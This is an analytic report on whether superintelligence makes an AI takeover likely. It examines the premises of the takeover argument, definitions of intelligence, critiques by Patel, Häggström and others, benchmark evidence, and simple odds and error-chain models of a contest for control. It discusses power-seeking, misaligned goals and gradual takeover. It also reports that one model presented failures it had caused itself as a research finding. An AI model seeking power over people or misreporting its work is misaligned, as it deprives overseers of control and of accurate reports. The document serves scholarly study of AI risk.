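# Does greater intelligence make an AI takeover likely, and can we judge so without a concrete scenario?

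## The argument and its two disputed steps

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over the future and humans cannot take it back. Most arguments that a takeover is likely start from intelligence. The reasoning is that humans hold power over other animals mainly because of their intelligence, so a far more intelligent machine would come to hold power over humans. Philosophers, computer scientists and political scientists disagree about how much this reasoning can support. Intelligence is one of several sources of power, and many who think the machine would win admit that they cannot say how it would do so.

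Writers put the argument in different ways, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Humans build superintelligence: AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Some of this AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want, and it seeks control in order to achieve those goals.
3. This AI is far more intelligent than the humans who would oppose it.
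4. In a contest for control of the world, the far more intelligent side usually wins.
5. So an AI takeover is likely.

From here on, this report assumes that premises 1 and 2 are true. It examines whether premises 3 and 4 are true and whether the conclusion follows.

### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

The worry predates today's AI systems, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) begins its history of the worry with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The modern form owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He thought humans had one advantage, which is that they get to make the first move.

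Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered the same comparison with chimpanzees in place of gorillas and judged it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas humans will shape many aspects of the AI they build. Partly for such reasons, Carlsmith and others restated the worry as a list of premises that readers could accept or reject one at a time.

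In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a best seller. In a chapter on the contest for control, titled *We'd Lose*, they argue that people would lose to an AI that is more competent than they are in general, just as they lose at chess to the program Stockfish. They add that nobody can predict exactly how people would lose, because that would take someone as good as the AI at achieving goals, but the book includes a fictional scenario. Reviewers were divided over the book. Kraus (2025) titled a review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

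Comparisons with weaker minds still appear in the literature. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the hope of controlling a superintelligence that is determined to resist with the idea that small children could control an adult.

### Superintelligence, takeover and decisive advantage

Definitions of superintelligence differ, and the choice of definition affects how much support premise 4 needs. Bostrom's superintelligence *greatly* exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Rendall and his co-authors reserve the word for a system far more capable than the most competent humans, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity as a whole in every strategically relevant activity, including economic,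 scientific and military ones. On that definition premise 4 needs little further support, because an AI that is much better than all of humanity at military activity has most of what it needs to win a war. Premise 1 uses a weaker definition, which compares the AI with the best individual humans and so leaves open whether it could beat billions of them organised into states, armies and companies.

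A takeover need not kill anyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems might disempower humans. In domination, the systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to feed and house themselves and to build decent lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Takeover as defined above is closest to disenfranchisement that humans cannot reverse. The definition excludes a human group using AI to seize power. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain an extreme amount of power, and that the case for expecting them to do so is speculative.

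A *decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. How large that is depends on the holder's situation. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler also has to survive every later attack. An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe that is not a takeover, by wrecking human civilisation and itself without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

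### The assumed premises

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Rendall and colleagues say these systems also play a crucial role in engineering new AI. But the systems do not yet outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so premise 1 is still a forecast.

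Many specialists share this forecast. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they report that the estimated date has since moved much closer.

Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways this can happen, both of which researchers have seen in small systems trained by reward. Sometimes the designers reward the wrong thing. One program, built to win a boat race but rewarded for points, steered in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Sometimes the reward is right but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training. A program that learned to gather shields as protection against monsters went on gathering them where there were no monsters. A system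 with the wrong goal would have reason to seek control, because money, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. It could harm people without being hostile, by using up what they live on.

None of this establishes premise 2. Some philosophers doubt that AI systems will have goals that lead them to try to take power, and others expect their makers to control those goals well enough. Granting the premise sets those doubts aside and leaves the narrower question of whether such an AI would succeed if it tried to take power.

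### From more intelligence to control

Premise 4 rests on the scaling premise, the more general claim that more intelligence gives a correspondingly larger chance of succeeding at a takeover. Everyone accepts a similar claim about small tasks, such as that a better planner will run a shop better. The dispute is over whether the advantage carries over to a task as large as taking control of the world from the people who now have it.

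The idea is common in live debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks debates about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records six chains, from four speakers, that run directly from an intelligence gap to a loss of control. These speakers reason that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans could not control it, negotiate with it or contest its power. Another fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, end with a misaligned superintelligence eliminating humanity.

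Academic writers sometimes build the scaling premise into a definition or an assumption, which makes it hard to find. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post presenting a philosophy paper, reconstructs the argument with a first premise that superintelligence is possible "and would be out of human control". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), use two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. The first premise already includes the step from capability to power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), call it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity, and then assume a system that can. These choices are reasonable in papers about something else, but they leave the scaling premise undefended.

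Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, comes closer to defending it. He argues that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, citing the speed of recent progress and what current systems can already do. He then argues that someone will build it, that aligning it is a hard technical problem, and that a misaligned version would try to disempower humanity. His last step is that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, humanity will be disempowered. If "capable" means that an attempt would succeed, this step is true by definition, and Dung has to show that it is possible to build AI whose attempt would succeed. If it means only that an attempt might succeed, the step does not follow.

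Carlsmith does state the step separately, as his fifth premise, and gives it its own probability. The premise is that power-seeking by AI systems will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. His argument also doesn't require superintelligence, only AI that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering or persuasion.

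### Fast destruction and gradual accrual of power

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) divides the basic case for catastrophe into three parts: superhuman AI will have goals, the goals will be bad for humans, and AI with bad goals will get its way. The third part, the claim that AI could take control, comes in two forms and holds if at least one of them is true.

In the fast form, superhuman AI destroys humanity rapidly. It might already be extraordinarily skilled at designing technology and scheming, or it might first gain that skill through an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI repeatedly improves itself. Grace notes that the AI would not necessarily need to be immensely intelligent, since minds only slightly better than ours might come up with highly destructive ideas. If so, premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs.

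In the gradual form, AI systems accumulate money, influence and resources until they control the future. Each gain can be small if their greater intelligence lets them do better than humans on average for long enough.

The two forms rely on the scaling premise in different ways. Fast destruction requires intelligence to quickly make up for nearly everything that humans have and the AI lacks. Gradual accrual requires only an advantage that keeps producing gains, but it gives humans time to notice and respond, and it assumes that an advantage in intelligence outweighs humans' large head start in everything else. Grace, who lists objections to every part of the case, knows of no reason to think that it must.

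Some arguments for gradual accrual don't depend on an intelligence gap. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so capable AI systems might gain substantial power through their numbers if they cooperated. They add that people may hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army gives AI control of its drones. A takeover could happen in these ways even if the scaling premise were false, so refuting that premise would not by itself show that humanity is safe.

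### Judging the outcome without a pathway

Even if the scaling premise is true in some form, someone who calls takeover likely still has to do so without a pathway, meaning a sequence of steps by which it could happen. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) concedes that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today, but argues that this is no ground for optimism because most goals such an AI could have would be very bad for humans. That is a reason to fear an AI that achieves its goals, but it does not show that the AI would achieve them.

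The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a takeover because it is hard to picture, but it shows only that an unimaginable threat may be real. Showing that a takeover is likely requires a further reason to expect one.

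### Possible, likely, and likely enough to act on

People on both sides of the debate slide between three conclusions:

- *Takeover is possible.* At least one pathway exists that nothing rules out.
- *Takeover is likely.* Given AI of the kind described in premises 1 and 2, humans would lose control more often than not.
- *Takeover is likely enough to act on.* The probability is high enough to justify the cost of reducing it.

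Published estimates of the risk cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. Grace ended her list of objections by calling the risk "a reasonable concern", but did not see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely". Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as a case for plausibility, well short of proof or very high probability.

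The case for acting does not depend on showing that takeover is likely. On an ordinary cost-benefit view, a precaution is worth taking when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of a takeover, *r* is the fraction of the risk the precaution would remove, *L* is the loss a takeover would bring, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. If the loss is as large as the human future, the precaution can be worth taking even when *p* is small. Rendall and his co-authors reason this way when they write that ignoring the danger would be foolish even for someone who thinks the concerns are probably unfounded. However, a precaution that removes almost none of the risk may not be worth taking, and some philosophers, including David Thorstad, question whether the probability is high enough to matter even on this view.

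Estimates such as Carlsmith's also concern a different question from the one that remains once premises 1 and 2 are granted. He multiplies the probability of his first premise by the probability of the second given the first, and so on through all six. Since no factor can be greater than 1, the product cannot exceed any of them. Anyone who puts the total above 10% must therefore put the fifth premise, that AI systems already seeking power go on to disempower humanity, above 10% as well, and may put it far higher. For example, someone who gave a 20% chance to everything that comes before the contest for control, and a 50% chance to the AI then winning it, would report an overall risk of 10%.

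## What intelligence means in the argument

The scaling premise links intelligence to success at a takeover, and the strength of that link depends on what "intelligence" means. Writers on AI risk use the word to mean either the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are, or the kind of cognitive ability that people use in examinations, mathematics and engineering. An argument that switches from one meaning to the other can look stronger than it is.

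### The goal definition

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to humans, dogs, robots and chatbots. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else scores badly because it can't achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

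They then turned the definition into a formula. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, where reward stands for progress towards the goal. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

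The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Nobody can use the formula to score a real agent directly, a drawback that *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tries to work around.

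### The cognitive definition

Other definitions list mental abilities. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a very general mental capability involving reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Modern tests go back to 1905, when the psychologist Alfred Binet gave children 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman called this correlation the *g* factor, for general intelligence. In 1923 Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

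An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it doesn't apply neatly to machines. The nearest equivalent for AI is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that are usually easy to grade, such as mathematics or programming problems.

Legg and Hutter see no conflict between the two definitions. In their view, capacities such as reasoning and planning let an agent achieve its goals, and intelligence is the *effect* of such capacities, possibly including some that humans lack. But what a capacity achieves also depends on the circumstances, and much of the disagreement about a contest for control of the world is about those circumstances.

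### A dilemma for the scaling premise

Under the goal definition, the scaling premise is nearly true by definition. Taking control of the world is a goal and the present world is an environment, so an agent that is much better at achieving goals across environments should be better at this one too. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the Legg-Hutter definition "measures what matters for control", because if two agents with very different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed.

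The word "typically" is necessary because the score is an average, so an agent could have the higher average and still do worse in a particular environment. A world full of organised humans is so complex that the formula gives it almost no weight. The formula also compares agents in the same situation, but in a real contest the two sides would start from very different positions, with humans holding the governments and the armies.

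One could repair the definition by counting only environments that resemble the real contest. The premise would then be that an agent better at winning such contests is more likely to win them, which is true but gives no information about any actual machine. The argument would depend entirely on premise 3, the claim that the AI is far more intelligent than the humans who would oppose it. Supporting that claim would require evidence that AI is good at gaining power, and proofs of hard theorems are not evidence of that.

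Under the cognitive definition, premise 3 is much easier to support, because researchers can measure how well an AI proves theorems or writes programs. Premise 4 becomes harder to support, because it is an empirical question whether an agent with more of this ability is correspondingly better at taking control of the world, and it may not be.

So each premise is easy to defend on one of the definitions, but the conclusion follows only if both premises use the same one. Someone who supports premise 3 with benchmark scores and premise 4 by saying that intelligent agents get what they want is using two different definitions.

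### Patel's objection

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes facing this dilemma in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he gave the goal definition. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes the point and adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel had in effect defined intelligence as power. He grants that such people are clever and competent, but they are not what people who worry about superintelligence have in mind.

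The Stalin example works better against Patel's conversational definition than against Legg and Hutter's. Stalin achieved his goals in one environment, where he controlled an army and a secret police. Legg and Hutter's measure covers many other environments, including ones where he would have had neither, and his career is weak evidence of how he would have done in those. Pei Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes, explicitly separates intelligence from resources by defining it as the capacity to adapt to an environment while short of knowledge and resources. Still, the example shows how easily people infer ability from results. A ruler's results also reflect luck and position, and so would those of an AI that someone had put in charge of a company.

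Patel then considers a cognitive definition of intelligence, as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. He says the most powerful people don't have the most of this skill, and points out that physicists don't run the world. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this skill than with height. He gives no figures for this, and testing it would require data on IQ, income and political office.

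Patel thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with whoever holds them. Trump has power because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading here because their rules isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

Patel's claim about training bears most directly on AI. Developers are making their systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding. Patel argues that getting smarter this way is not strongly correlated with power, so a system could become superhuman at science and technology without learning a politician's skills. He doesn't deny that AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone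 else in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this is a better model than a single AI outthinking everyone. If humans did not control those firms, the result could look much like the gradual takeover that Grace describes.

### Whether AI could learn the skills that bring power

Judging whom to trust, reading an audience and striking a bargain are things people do with their brains. If these are cognitive skills, an AI can in principle learn them. Patel's point about coding describes how developers train AI today, not the limits of what they could train it to do. These skills may be harder to train than coding, though, because a program runs or fails within seconds, whereas a political strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun it a million times.

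The physicists are also a poor comparison. Few of them have tried to run the world, so their absence from government is weak evidence of how they would do if they tried. Ambition, charisma and a tolerance for risk also affect who gains power, but intelligence can still be a strong influence. Premise 2 already assumes ambition, so the fair comparison is between people who all want power but differ in intelligence.

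Anyone who grants premise 1 also concedes part of what Patel disputes, because AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would outperform the best politicians and negotiators at most of their mental work. His objection therefore counts mainly against people who expect superintelligence to emerge from more and more training on technical work. It still applies in part to premise 1, because the exceptions that "nearly all" allows might include skills that matter in a struggle for power. Even an AI with all of a president's skills would also lack a president's authority. In the rest of this report, *intelligence* means cognitive ability in this broad sense, including persuasion and political judgement, because evidence could then support or refute the scaling premise.

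Patel also contrasts one brilliant mind with the large groups of people that hold power. But a system that can copy itself is already a group. A reader commenting on Patel's essay combined this reply with the one about learning. The reader wrote that a genius physicist may be an idiot about social matters, and a politician may not grasp what physics and technology make possible. One AI, trained on the right data, could understand both, and thousands of its instances could cooperate toward the same goals. This is a good answer to the picture of a lone genius but a weaker one to the point about authority, since a president's power depends on the cooperation of millions of people who are not copies of the president.

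### Müller and Cannon's charge, and Häggström's answer

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claimed that the standard argument for existential risk switches between two notions of intelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out their case and then answers it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

Müller and Cannon give the argument two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon say the first premise concerns *general* intelligence, a collection of cognitive abilities that matches or exceeds the human level in every relevant respect. They say the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability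 to reason in pursuit of whatever goal one has, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example.

The difference matters to Müller and Cannon because general intelligence includes ethical reasoning. An AI that is superhuman in every domain can reason about ethics better than any human. Even if its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it should realise that killing everyone to do so is wrong and adopt a better goal. They tentatively conclude that no single notion of intelligence makes both premises true.

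Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. The paperclip AI could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would need a standard for "better", and it would use its current goal. Keeping that goal usually leads to more paperclips, so the AI would switch only in special cases, such as when a more powerful AI promised it a huge number of paperclips for doing so. It could also fully understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments without caring about breaking them.

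Häggström admits that his answer fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. He doubts that all three are true but gives the combination some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk. Even if all three are true, humans might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour preserving them.

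Most of this exchange is about whether the AI's goals would be bad, which premise 2 assumes. But Häggström's solution makes the scaling premise harder to defend. If the argument uses instrumental intelligence throughout, someone has to show that the AI would have enough of it to escape human control. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. Even if he's right, it doesn't follow that every aspect serves the goal of taking power. Skill at proving theorems, for example, might do little to help an AI rule people.

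### The uneven abilities of current models

Existing AI systems give some idea of how much the two definitions can differ. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which is close to the cognitive definition because it combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own employees' work and grades the results by hand. These tasks are closer to the goal definition, because a model has to gather context, use tools and finish the job.

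In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported results for six models on work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, score about the same there, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

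A model's score is the share of items on a grading list that its work satisfied. Those may be the easy items, so a score of 65% does not mean that the model can do two-thirds of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain this in *We tried to automate Epoch*, in their account of an October round with earlier models. That round covered 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back every time if a human had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

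Other people who test models describe the same pattern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles greatly to work out what the user wanted. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether it could run the business, and he doubts that AI can yet do so consistently without help. Of all these tests, his comes closest to measuring the skills a takeover would need, because it involves acquiring money in the real world.

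AI models' abilities are uneven even within technical work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. "More intelligent" suggests a single scale, and models whose strengths differ like this may not fit on one.

These results support Patel's view that a model can have technical ability without being able to get things done, but the gap may not last. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The failures of current models are a reason not to infer from benchmark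 scores alone that an AI has the abilities it would need to win a contest for control. They are no evidence that a superintelligence would lose one, because a superintelligence as premise 1 defines it would do nearly all of this work better than Epoch's employees. The tests also involve no opponent, so a model that could complete every task on Epoch's list might still fail against people trying to stop it.

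## Does an advantage on small tasks carry over to a very large one?

A takeover would be a much larger task than any on which AI has beaten people. It would probably need many steps, perhaps over months or years, against determined opponents. According to the scaling premise, more intelligence gives a correspondingly larger chance of success even at a task like this. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers can use simple models to work out what the premise requires, and they now have a good deal of data on how AI performance changes as tasks get longer.

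### Why the relation cannot be proportional

Doubling an agent's intelligence can't always double its chance of success, because an agent with a 60% chance would then have a 120% chance. Doubling also requires a scale with equal units, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. Unlike one more degree Celsius, which is always the same increase in temperature, one more point on a benchmark may be a small increase in capability or a huge one.

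So "correspondingly larger" has to mean something looser, and at least three relations would fit:

- *Rising.* Every gain in intelligence raises the chance of success, though by less and less as the chance nears 100%.
- *Levelling off.* The chance rises for a while and then stops well short of 100%, because something other than intelligence limits it.
- *Threshold.* The chance stays close to zero until intelligence reaches some level, and then climbs steeply.

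These can look the same at the low end, so results from weaker systems are poor evidence of which one is true. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a similar point about the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is only one early point on a curve, from when the easy discoveries were still there to be made, so it is no evidence that the slope stays the same.

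### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

Chess players use a relation of the rising kind. An Elo rating is a score of playing strength, and the difference *d* between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so equal players have an expected score of 0.5 each. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and one rated 800 points higher has 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The first 400 points add about 0.41 to the expected score, and the next 400 add only about 0.08.

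The pattern is simpler in odds because, leaving draws aside, each additional 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, from 1:1 to 10:1 to 100:1. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 100%, so a workable version of the scaling premise would be that equal gains in intelligence multiply the odds of success by the same factor.

The Elo formula can't show that this is true of a takeover, because players earn their ratings by winning games. Someone would have to show that greater cognitive ability improves the chance of winning a contest for control of the world.

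Gaining rating points can also take a lot of computing power. Thorstad cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He takes this as a reason to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively. In a contest, though, a linear gain in Elo multiplies the odds of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points. A hundredfold increase then turns an even match into odds of 10:1, and a ten-thousandfold increase turns it into 100:1. Weather forecasting has no opponent, so linear gains there don't have this multiplying effect.

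### A contest with unequal resources

In an ordinary chess game both players start with the same pieces. (Players have also measured how much extra skill makes up for missing ones.) In a contest for the world the AI would start far behind, and a simple model shows how skill and resources might trade off. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of its quantities for a takeover:

odds of the AI winning = (q × r)^m

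Here *r* is the AI's resources divided by its opponent's, and *q* is the AI's quality advantage, meaning how many times more it achieves with each unit of resources. The exponent *m* is how strongly the outcome follows strength. When *m* is 0 the contest is a coin toss, and when *m* is large the stronger side almost always wins. If the AI has 1% of its opponent's resources, its chances of winning are:

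| Quality advantage (q) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

An AI that uses its resources ten times as well as humans do would still probably lose, because it would need to use them a hundred times as well to have an even chance. Past that point its chance of winning rises quickly, especially when *m* is high, and the relation starts to look like a threshold. If *q* could never exceed 20, however intelligent the AI became, its chance would level off at about 17% with *m* at 1 and about 4% with *m* at 2. The same formula can therefore produce all three relations, depending on facts about the world that are not part of what "intelligence" means.

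An AI with a quality advantage of 10 could also reach even odds without becoming any smarter, by gradually building up its resources from 1% to 10% of its opponent's. Grace describes this kind of takeover. Early theft or earnings could therefore matter more than a further gain in intelligence.

The model's weakest assumption is that quality multiplies resources. Some work needs experiments and materials that thinking can't replace, and a hundredfold advantage in thinking may help very little with that work.

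### Tasks with many steps

A large task can also be treated as a chain of small ones. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. A chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

This arithmetic also shows how a small advantage can grow, though people often cite it as a reason to doubt long AI plans. On a single step, an agent with 99.9% reliability is barely distinguishable from one with 99%. Over a hundred steps, the more reliable agent succeeds more than twice as often. Over a thousand, it succeeds 37% of the time and the other about 0.004%. Both agents do worse as the task gets longer, but the ratio between their success rates keeps growing.

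Agents also notice mistakes and repair them. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *c* is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of completing the task is

(1 − e × (1 − c))^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each of a hundred steps, it succeeds about 61% of the time when it repairs half its errors and about 90% of the time when it repairs nine in ten. Repairing nine in ten errors therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many. A better planner might also find a plan with fewer steps.

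How many errors an AI could repair during a takeover depends partly on its opponents. A bug in a program stays there until someone fixes it, but people who discovered an AI stealing computing power might shut it down. If failed attempts went unnoticed, the AI could try again. With a plan that has a 37% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 75%.

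### How errors add up in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four similar versions, and a model passed a set only if it answered every version correctly on all four tries, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but passed only 86% of the sets on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole sets.

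However, errors added up more slowly than the simple model predicts. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have let it pass about 70% of the sets. It passed 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, which retrying would not have fixed. More reasoning did help, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passing 35% of the sets at low effort and 68% at its highest setting.

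These error rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The models also had no tools and no chance to find out that an answer was wrong. Human testers made mistakes too. They were right 91% of the time on the original version of each question, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that more than one of four testers missed. So the models' unreliability doesn't obviously give humans an advantage, although human organisations have ways of checking one another's work.

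Other researchers test models on longer tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a human expert when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. Horizons at higher reliability are much shorter. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 80% horizons of models at the time were only a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizons. They also found that, in failed runs, a later model was markedly better than an early GPT-4 model at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them.

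Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its 50% horizon would then work like a half-life. An AI that completed half of all week-long tasks would complete a quarter of two-week tasks and about one in a thousand ten-week tasks. If so, even a very capable AI would have almost no chance of completing a project that would take a human years.

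Ord gave up this hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't establish that either. If some tasks are easy and some hard, each with its own constant failure rate, agents will fail nearly all the long hard tasks, and their successes at long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones. The overall curve then flattens as if agents became more reliable during a task. METR's results contain such a mixture. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

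Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did the same artificial task at two lengths. When the task had twice as many steps, accuracy fell even on the early steps that both lengths shared. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. If real projects behave like this, multiplying success rates from short tasks will overstate the chance of completing a long one.

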